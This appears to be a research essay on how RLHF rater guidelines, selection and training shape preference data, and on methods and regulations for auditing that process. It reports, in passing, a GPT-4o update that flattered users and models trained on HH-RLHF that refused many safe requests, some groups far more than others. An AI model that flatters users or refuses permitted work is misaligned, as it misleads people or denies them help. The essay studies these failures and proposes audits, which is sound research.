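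If so, a company can lose the effect of good rater guidelines without changing the guidelines or the ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reassuring answer has a reward gap of −0.85 based on trained raters' judgments and +1.10 based on users' clicks. If clicks make up 30% of the total reward, the combined gap is −0.27, and at β = 0.1 the model gives the reassuring answer about 7% of the time. If clicks make up 50%, the gap is +0.13 and the model gives that answer about 78% of the time.

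Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users who tried it liked it, and the company had no test that specifically tracked flattery. The episode is unusual evidence because the changed behaviour appeared in a widely used product. But OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and its account includes no results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would show how much each change contributed.

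### Why a behaviour is hard to trace to raters

Other training has already shaped a model's answers by the time raters judge them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *Value Drifts* by asking models 550 questions, on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change, at many points during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early, while the models were learning to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model imitated answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of that training. When it imitated answers from Alpaca, another collection, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points. These results also weaken Juzek and Ward's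 comparison of the two Llama versions, because the versions differ in instruction tuning as well as preference training. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause word overuse, but they did not test it separately on Llama.

Example answers can carry the effects of another company's raters. Bhatia and colleagues think that WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback, so a model trained on WildChat may learn some of the caution that OpenAI's raters rewarded, even if its developer hired no raters.

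Preference training came next and usually moved the models' opinions less, though its effect depended heavily on the method. With one set of preference data, supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points under a method called SimPO. Under DPO, they rose by 1 point and opposing answers rose by 10. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes in these runs minimal, but a 27-point rise is hard to describe that way. Ali and colleagues found that DPO lowered toxicity about eight times as much as another method, GRPO, with the same ratings. Differences that large could easily hide the effect of a new guideline if a company changed its training method at the same time.

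AI raters and later rounds of training also make the effect harder to trace. Skywork trained its reward models on 26 million pairs, of which fewer than 500,000 had full human checks. The human verdicts also served as examples for AI raters, which judged many of the other pairs. A human rater's standard could therefore spread to many pairs she never saw, or the AI raters could replace it with their own. Later training can then change the model again. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it builds each one from many small adjustments.

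Bhatia and colleagues also found that preference data often have little effect on a model's opinions because the winning and losing answers in standard datasets usually take much the same position. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, preference training did change the models' opinions. The answers in Ali and colleagues' study, written in roles from patriarch to empath, probably also differed more than usual, so ordinary preference data might produce smaller gaps between groups.

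The answers that raters compare therefore matter as much as the guidelines they are trained on. If a company writes a careful rule about how its model should discuss immigration but shows its raters two equally neutral answers, their choices will mostly teach the model which answer is better written.

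## Can the effect be detected in the preference data?

A typical entry in preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the rater preferred. Researchers have several ways to infer from many such entries what the raters valued. Finding out whether the raters learned those values in training is much harder and usually requires records that public datasets don't include.

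In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the differences between two answers "measurable preferences", and the ones that predict which answer wins "expressed preferences". They compared PRISM with Community Alignment, another public dataset, whose participants had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and mostly differed in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. The two groups of raters had different things to choose between, which could be mistaken for a difference in what they cared about if someone looked only at the results.

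### Labelling values

The simplest approach is to list values and count how often each appears. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) based its list on papers from nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and grouped the values under seven headings, from information seeking to empathy and helpfulness. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on a shared set of 200 was 0.85, so they could apply the headings consistently.

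They used these labels to train a classifier, which then labelled all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. It was about 80% accurate in testing, and people who checked 500 of its labels judged 84% of them correct. Information seeking and wisdom were the most common values in all three datasets, while well-being, justice and rights were among the rarest.

These counts describe what the texts are about better than what raters preferred. Obi and colleagues classified rejected answers as well as chosen ones, and a value that is equally common in both is not evidence of a preference. For one of the other datasets, they used the first answer to each question, whether or not it was the preferred one. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (about 100 words) of each text. The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair are identical until the model's last reply, so in a long conversation the classifier may never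 have reached the replies that raters were comparing.

### Working back to the rules

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles from preference data, whereas an AI rater normally starts with principles and uses them to judge answers. A language model reads pairs of answers, with the winner marked, and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method then groups similar proposals, tests them on the data and keeps a short list, which the researchers call a constitution. To check the list, they give it to an AI rater and count how often the rater picks the same winners as the original raters.

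The researchers tested the method on artificial data made with known principles, and on human choices from sources including PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers. The artificial data allow a stricter test, because the researchers know which principles the method should find. With human raters, a list of principles can predict the choices well even if the raters used different ones. If the cautious answers in a dataset are also the longer ones, "prefer caution" and "prefer length" will predict the choices equally well. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) builds on the method to measure personality traits in models, such as wordiness and heavy use of emoji.

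Movva and colleagues compute how the two answers in each pair differ, instead of asking a language model to guess at principles. They convert each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to represent these differences with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". To test the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed.

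The last step estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, and ℓ is the difference in length. The number β measures the preference for the feature between answers of equal length, γ measures the preference for length, and α measures any general preference for the answer in position A. Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results, with β converted into percentage points.

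| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
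| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Movva and colleagues conclude that the result in the last row reflects a dislike of irrelevant advice, although it looks like hostility to environmentalism. Of the raters, 75% described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user had asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer began by saying that sustainability should come first. A reward model might still learn to mark down sustainability even when a user has asked about it.

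Chatbot Arena's visitors and HH-RLHF's raters seem to disagree about refusals. The visitors voted on answers to their own requests, while Anthropic told its raters to identify the more harmful reply. Because the people, the instructions and the answers all differed, the comparison can't show which of them caused the apparent disagreement.

Movva and colleagues measured how much the features explain using AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. In HH-RLHF, however, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave most of what a model can learn from that dataset undescribed.

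The researchers also compared the features with reasons that Community Alignment's raters wrote for their choices. In 60% of cases, at least one of the four active features matched the rater's reason, compared with 33% for four features picked at random. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature only had to share a topic with the reason to count as a match. For example, if a rater praised an answer for discussing AI, that reason would match the feature "does not discuss AI".

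Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. They found a statistically significant link with raters' choices for 43 of their own 50 features and 28 of the other method's 50. Inverse Constitutional AI found broader principles and missed that Chatbot Arena raters disliked refusals, but its features did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when features from both methods were used together to explain the same choices.

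Their best evidence that such a feature matters is an experiment in which they swapped the winners and losers in the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After training on the changed data, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. The votes against refusals had therefore made the reward model less safe. The experiment doesn't show why visitors voted that way.

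### Before and after in a reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, look for the effect in reward models. They compared two from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had learned from three other datasets, and the other from those three and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features each text had. Helpfulness and harmlessness were "target" features, which the data were meant to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated how many points each feature added to the score:

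score = starting level for the prompt + sum of β for every feature present + error

β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, while β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The second model's scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. Its training added HH-RLHF, so the comparison is good evidence that the HH-RLHF data taught the model to reward harmlessness.

In 26% of pairs, the second model still scored the answer the human had rejected higher, which Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". Some of these disagreements are probably due to rater mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human's choice in only 34% of the pairs where both reward models disagreed with it, compared with 86% of the pairs where both models agreed with it. As in Anthropic's own comparison with its researchers, training may have averaged out many of the raters' mistakes.

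Sorting features into targets and spoilers also requires knowing what the developer wanted. Revel and colleagues count protecting privacy as a spoiler, but it was among the features the second model rewarded most, and Anthropic may well have wanted it rewarded. Guidelines would normally settle this, but Anthropic let its raters decide what "harmless" meant.

### What won in the harmlessness data

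Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read and classified about 4,200 winning answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% were refusals on safety grounds or explanations of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse.

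Anthropic had told the raters to consider only harm, so preferring a garbled answer to a dangerous one was correct and doesn't necessarily mean they had low standards. The percentages are approximate, since only one researcher classified each answer, and "unhelpful" included requests for more information, which are sometimes sensible.

Chehbouni and colleagues also used DPO to train three older models on the data. GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both safe and unsafe requests when trained only on the helpfulness part. When trained on both parts, it refused 61% of unsafe requests and 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers. Some of these apologised for not understanding the question, which the model had probably learned from the garbled answers marked as preferred in the data. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so their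 figures include some of these apologies.

Refusals also varied by group. The same model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appeared more often in the harmlessness part of the data, where people were trying to provoke the model. When the researchers removed every prompt with such a word, refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23%. Refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61% to 49%, so the change may partly reflect weaker safety training. In another model, refusals of safe requests rose slightly. If the uneven use of these words explains the bias, it came from the prompts people wrote, and better training in how to choose between answers would have done little to prevent it.

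### An audit of an AI rater

GPT-4, not human raters, scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset with four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a popular version of the dataset pairs the highest-scoring answer, as the winner, with one of the other three, chosen at random, as the loser.

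*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, checked 500 of these pairs with other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, matched UltraFeedback's labels in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, respectively. Skywork's result is the more independent check because Skywork was not trained on UltraFeedback. ArmoRM's separate safety score matched the labels in only 45.2% of pairs. The study argues that UltraFeedback's labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality.

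That is plausible, but 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and with 500 pairs the margin of error runs from about 41% to almost 50%. The safety score was nearly unrelated to the labels, which could happen even if helpfulness and safety rarely conflict. For example, a safety score can barely distinguish between two answers that explain how to cook rice. A stronger test would use only pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one.

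In this case the likely cause is easy to find because the scoring criteria are public. GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but was not asked to score safety. An auditor who had only the labels might have blamed GPT-4's own values.

### A test for distressed raters

Preference data could also reflect the conditions in which raters work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who read distressing material for long periods may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. Their paper, dated 30 September, includes illustrative calculations and a plan to test this hypothesis, but no experimental results.

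If a fraction f of judgements come from distressed raters, and distress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Under ideal training with β at 0.1, a model would then give the comforting answer about 77% of the time. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

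Sharing a workplace also makes raters less informative than their number suggests. If people work in groups of n, and ρ measures how alike the judgements within a group are, the number of independent raters is roughly the actual number divided by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters when ρ is 0.1. Nobody has measured ρ for this kind of work.

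The most direct prediction is that raters' preference for comforting answers should grow with the time they have spent on distressing material. Testing this requires each rater's work history, which companies don't publish. The proposed pilot study would instead give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and measure how they respond to distress. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model, so the pilot can't show whether tired or upset people influenced it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that the pilot would only test their measurements.

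### The same 70% from three causes

In an invented dataset, every pair contains a cautious answer and a franker one, and the cautious answer wins 70% of the time. The company could have arrived at this figure in any of these ways:

- It hired everyone who applied and gave them no guidance, and they happened to choose the cautious answer 70% of the time.
- Its raters would have chosen the cautious answer 40% of the time, but the guidelines told them to favour caution.
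- Only 40% of applicants preferred caution, but a qualification test rejected most of the others, so 70% of the raters it hired did.

If each answer has the same chance of winning in each case, the data will look the same apart from random variation. A classifier, a list of principles, a regression or a reward model has only these data to use, so it will give the same result in all three cases. With a larger dataset, we could estimate the 70% more precisely, but that would not help explain it.

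The cause still matters to the company. If users complain that the model is too cautious, removing the guideline could solve the problem in the second case, but in the third the company would have to change its test.

Real data sometimes contain clues to the raters' guidelines. If answers with "I know what that's like" lose nearly every time, while equally warm answers without the phrase often win, a written rule against it is a likely explanation. But raters could also have learned to dislike the phrase from using chatbots, and most guidelines are less specific than such a rule.

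### Records that separate the causes

To tell the three cases apart, a company needs records of who made each choice, what instructions they had, and what they had chosen before.

| Record | Comparison it makes possible | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifiers | Between raters, or between one rater's earlier and later choices | They reveal nothing about applicants who were turned away |
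| Guideline versions and dates | Choices just before and just after a change | New raters or a new model may have arrived in the same week |
| Repeated items | The same rater's choice on the same pair under old and new guidelines | People remember some pairs and change their minds about others |
| Ratings from before training | All applicants with those hired, and those hired before and after training | Practice alone can change how people judge |
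| Random assignment to instructions | Similar groups of raters with different guidelines | Small groups may differ by luck, and raters may talk to each other |

The Community Alignment dataset includes rater identifiers, which let Movva and colleagues follow individuals. Its raters strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but an estimated 18% of them leaned the other way. Without identifiers, those people's choices would look like noise. Raters' views on sustainability also varied with their politics and country. Of the seven datasets, only this one had enough ratings per person for Movva and colleagues to test predictions tailored to individual raters.

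Ratings from before training help to separate selection from teaching. Suppose all applicants judge a set of pairs before they receive any guidance, and choose the cautious answer 40% of the time. Those who later pass the qualification test had chosen it 55% of the time. After training, they choose it 70% of the time. The total change is then

70 − 40 = (55 − 40) + (70 − 55)

Selection accounts for 15 points, and what happened to the raters after hiring accounts for the other 15. The pairs used for this baseline should not also be the test questions. Otherwise, people who passed partly through lucky guesses would look more cautious at the start than they were, and the company would overestimate the effect of selection.

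Dates and repeated items can narrow down the possible causes of the second 15 points. If the hired raters judge 200 of the old pairs again after a new guideline, and switch to the cautious answer on 40 and away from it on 10, the cautious share rises from 55% to 70%. The ordinary inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues wanted to measure is unlikely to produce such an uneven split. The raters and the answers are the same, so neither can explain the rise. Something other than the guideline still might, such as a news story that week about a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

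Random assignment can separate the effect of the sentence about caution from that of the news story, because the story affects both groups. The company trains 100 new raters in the same way, but includes the sentence for only a randomly chosen half. If those 50 choose the cautious answer 70% of the time and the others 58%, the sentence accounts for 12 points. The remaining 3 of the 15 points would come from the rest of the training, practice or outside events, assuming the new raters resemble the earlier ones.

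Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for groups also applies here, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 100 pairs and ρ is 0.1, the 5,000 choices in each group are equivalent to about 460 independent ones. The margin of error on the 12 points is then about 6 points, compared with 2 if all the choices were independent. Recruiting more raters would reduce the margin much more than giving the same people more pairs.

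The methods for finding values in preference data would be more useful in such an experiment. Movva and colleagues' procedure could compare the two groups' choices on every feature it finds, including ones the company had not thought to check. The company might learn, for example, that the sentence about caution also made raters prefer longer answers.

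## Can outsiders audit the procedure itself?

A company could readily run that experiment and keep the result private. To repeat it, an outsider would need the guidelines, the qualification test and the answers that raters compared. Few leading developers publish any of these for their current models.

### What developers disclose

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched three years of public documents on six model families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, for answers to ten questions. One question was how each developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. Developers were fairly open about the format of the rating task, such as whether raters ranked several answers or chose between two, but gave little detail about the raters' selection, training or backgrounds.

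Large companies have also become less forthcoming about their raters, and their most detailed accounts of rater training are several years old. OpenAI described its screening of raters at length for InstructGPT in 2022, but Chalkidis found nothing more about screening in its documents on GPT-4 and later models, and nothing on which aim comes first when two conflict. Anthropic's 2022 paper covered hiring, instructions and the raters' demographics. In its document on Claude 3, the company wrote only that outside platforms engage and manage the people who choose between answers. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects behind the first Gemini models, but did not specify whether these included preference data.

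A company that doesn't describe the step may still perform it, and nobody can find out by reading documents. Even a full description can mislead readers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers supplied prompts and its contractors ranked the answers, but Chalkidis treats the customers as the source of the preference data and finds it unclear how they produced it without guidelines.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of a yearly assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Twelve of the indicators are about how a company acquires its training data, and three of those 12 concern people who produce data for the company: who supplies the data, what instructions the workers get, and what pay and protections they have.

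On average, companies met 31% of the 12 indicators. Without IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which mainly sell to other businesses, the remaining ten companies averaged 15%. OpenAI met one indicator. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company disclosed nothing about the sources of its new human-generated data. The question required little detail, since the sample answer supplied with it is one sentence attributing the data to an internal team and an outside vendor. OpenAI prepared its own submission, so the researchers can't simply have overlooked a document.

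Meta discloses less than it used to. Wan and colleagues report that it has stopped disclosing its instructions for creating data, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Its published account of qualification tests dates from Llama 2.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores are only partly comparable because 55 of the 100 indicators were new. A clearer sign of declining cooperation is that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

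Even full marks would not make an audit possible, because no indicator covers qualification tests, calibration or the dates on which guidelines changed.

### A survey, or a set of moderation rules?

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treat RLHF as a mixture of two older practices, surveys and content moderation. It collects, filters and combines people's judgements, as a survey does, and it determines what a model will and won't write, much as content moderation determines what may appear on a website. With both practices in mind, they read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, concentrating on how the company selected and instructed raters.

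D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF, viewed as a survey, falls short of established standards on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to) and on defining the population that the raters represent. They find similar faults in how developers combine and interpret the answers. Viewed as moderation, RLHF is hard to scrutinise because its rules are embedded in the trained system. They conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge how well a released model serves people with different values.

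The two comparisons call for different disclosures. A reputable pollster publishes the wording of the questions, the dates and a description of the sample. A social network publishes its rules and often lets users appeal when it removes their posts. Chatbot users never see the answers that were rejected during training or the rule for rejecting them.

Survey standards also suit some projects better than others. A company that hires raters to extend its own judgement, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not need a representative sample, and publishing its rules matters more than publishing its sampling plan. But if a company presents its raters' choices as what people in general want, it should be able to show which people it asked and how.

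### Public principles and private guidelines

Companies disclose much more about how their models should behave than about where their training data come from, which includes what they tell raters. The table gives the share of indicators that some of the companies met in the 2025 index. The middle column covers four indicators, including which behaviours a company permits and how it wants its models to answer.

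| Company | Intended behaviour | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% |
| Google | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, illustrates the difference. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

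Raters still need details such as the leaked Project Lily rule against "I know what that's like". A reader who knew only the five values could not have predicted this rule, because honesty counts against the phrase but care could count in its favour.

No company seems to publish a document linking its principles to its rater guidelines. Such a document would list the guideline that puts each principle into practice, the dates when that guideline applied and the batches of ratings collected under it. Without one, a critic can show that a model departs from its maker's principles but can't tell why. The guideline may have departed from the principle, the raters may have departed from the guideline, or model training may have weakened the raters' preference.

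### What the rules require

China has come closest to regulating the procedure. A draft national standard from April 2024 sets requirements for people who label data for generative AI, and explicitly covers preference data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation in October 2025 as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. CSET notes that China issued the final version in April 2025, but it had found no public copy of the full text when it released the translation, so the final requirements may differ from the draft.

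Under the draft, an organisation that runs a rating project must train and assess its raters, and allow only those who pass to start work. It must retest them periodically, and record the assessments and how it selected people. Nobody may do more than one of the jobs of rating, reviewing, arbitrating and supervising on the same task. If raters disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and records it. When someone corrects a judgement, the organisation must record the old and new versions, who made each, and when.

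An auditor could use that log of corrections to see how often reviewers overruled raters and in which direction. The draft also describes how to inspect a project by checking the records, questioning randomly chosen raters about the rules, and re-examining a sample of their work.

However, these inspections show only that raters followed the rules. A whole batch of safety data fails if more than 5% of its entries break them. CSET points out that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of the Communist Party. Even a project that taught every rater to prefer the censored answer would pass. The draft also lists no requirement to keep old versions of the rules, so an inspector might be unable to tell which rules raters had to follow a year earlier.

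The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The summary covers where the data came from, so a company could complete it without revealing any of its rater guidelines. Developers can also sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Wan and colleagues, the code only encourages them to consider making their documentation public.

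European regulators can ask for more than the public sees. The EU AI Act requires developers to document their training methods, their main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, and to give regulators this documentation on request. Rater guidelines arguably belong in it, since a reward model is trained to predict the choices raters make under those guidelines, but the Act doesn't mention them.

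In the United States, the nearest equivalent is voluntary. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and will probably determine whether the auditors look at rater training. If the standards cover only security and dangerous capabilities, the auditors will have little reason to read the rater guidelines. Because a new guideline can change how a model answers millions of people, it would be reasonable to require a named person's approval and a dated record, as for a change to important software.

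### An audit that outsiders could carry out

Outsiders have already gained access to firms that employ raters. Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, scores companies on working conditions. For its report on Appen, a large supplier of data workers, Fairwork (2025) surveyed staff at a centre in the Philippines, interviewed 14 of them in depth and took evidence from management. It gave Appen 4 out of 10. Fairwork's *Tinkogroup Final Report* (2026), on an Estonian supplier, describes a certificate that depends on follow-up audits. These assessments cover labour conditions, not guidelines, but an auditor of rater training would need much the same access.

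She would begin by requesting records:

- every version of the guidelines, with dates
- the qualification test, its answer key and all candidates' results
- the feedback and chat messages that taught raters how to apply the guidelines
- each rater's choices under a pseudonym, including choices the company discarded
- a list of which batches went into which model, and how much weight each had

A company might show an auditor only the materials that make it look good. To prevent this, the auditor could pick several past dates at random and request all the rater training and calibration materials in force on each date.

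Next, the auditor has other people repeat some of the ratings. Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer answers that present both sides of a political question. In the company's data, raters chose the both-sides answer over a more definite one 64% of the time. The auditor draws 400 of these pairs at random and recruits an independent panel. She randomly assigns half of the panel to work from the original guidelines and the other half from a copy without that sentence. Panel members don't know that two versions exist, which answer won originally or which company made the model. The auditor, not the company, should choose which sentence to remove, because the company would be tempted to offer a harmless one.

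With 400 pairs, the margin of error on a share near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. This assumes that the 400 judgements are independent, which they won't quite be if each person judges many pairs. By the formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for groups, with ρ at 0.1, 20 people who judge 20 pairs each provide as much information as 138 independent judgements, and the margin grows to about 8 points. With 100 people judging four pairs each, it stays below 6.

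Both halves of the panel should judge the same pairs, because this makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the both-sides answer wins 252 of 400 pairs (63%) under the original guidelines and 196 (49%) under the altered ones, with 80 pairs changing from a win to a loss and 24 from a loss to a win. The difference is 14 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points if the judgements are independent. If each half had judged a different set of 400 pairs, the margin would have been about 7 points.

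The auditor then compares the panel's choices with the company's 64%.

| Panel, original guidelines | Panel, without the sentence | Likely explanation of the company's 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 49% | The sentence produced the preference |
| 63% | 62% | People like the panel's members prefer both-sides answers anyway |
| 50% | 37% | The sentence matters, but something else pushed the company's raters further the same way |
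| 50% | 49% | The sentence does little, and the preference came from somewhere else |

In the last two rows, "something else" could be the qualification test, feedback from trainers or a different mix of people. A second panel could help separate these causes by going through the company's own test and calibration before it starts rating. This matters most where the written guidelines contain only part of the standard, as in OpenAI's summarisation project.

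A third copy of the guidelines, with the sentence reworded but its meaning unchanged, would show how much wording alone changes raters' choices. The methods for inferring values from preference data could help the auditor decide which preferences to test.

None of this is expensive. Judging 400 pairs under each of two versions of the guidelines takes 800 judgements. At ten minutes each and the $150 an hour that some expert raters earn, they would cost $20,000. The main difficulty is getting the records.

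### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Companies often cite competition as a reason to withhold information. Wan and colleagues report that, for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Google cited trade secrets as its reason for withholding details of computing power and model design. It withheld details of training data because of the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples where a developer will collect them.

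Rater guidelines are less secret than a model's design, since hundreds of contractors may read them and several sets have leaked. They could still save a rival years of working out what makes an answer good. Confidential access removes most of this risk. The auditor reads the guidelines on the company's premises and publishes only the topic of the guideline sentence she tested, the panel's results and the margins of error.

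The company could also try to game the audit by showing the auditor unobjectionable guidelines while trainers taught raters the real standard by word of mouth. The repeated ratings would reveal some of this, because a panel that followed the written guidelines would not reproduce the company's data. Interviews with raters would reveal more, provided their managers did not choose who took part.

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one who asks for records the company would rather not share. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the company.

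Privacy is a serious concern too. A rater's choices about religion, abortion or immigration can reveal her own opinions, and she may fear losing her job if she talks to an auditor. Pseudonyms give limited protection, because a manager who knows the shift schedule could recognise someone from when she made her choices. The auditor should keep interview notes away from the company and avoid publishing results for very small groups.

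Users need protection as well, because some prompts come from their conversations. An audit could use only prompts that raters wrote or that users agreed to share, though these may be less varied than the rest.

If access is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor's account of what the guidelines contain. That would not satisfy D'Alonzo and colleagues, who want people to be able to scrutinise the values that RLHF builds into a model. A company could partly meet this demand by publishing its rules on tone and disputed values and withholding those on subjects such as weapons or break-ins, where the details might help a criminal. Publishing the rule against "I know what that's like", for example, would put no one at risk.
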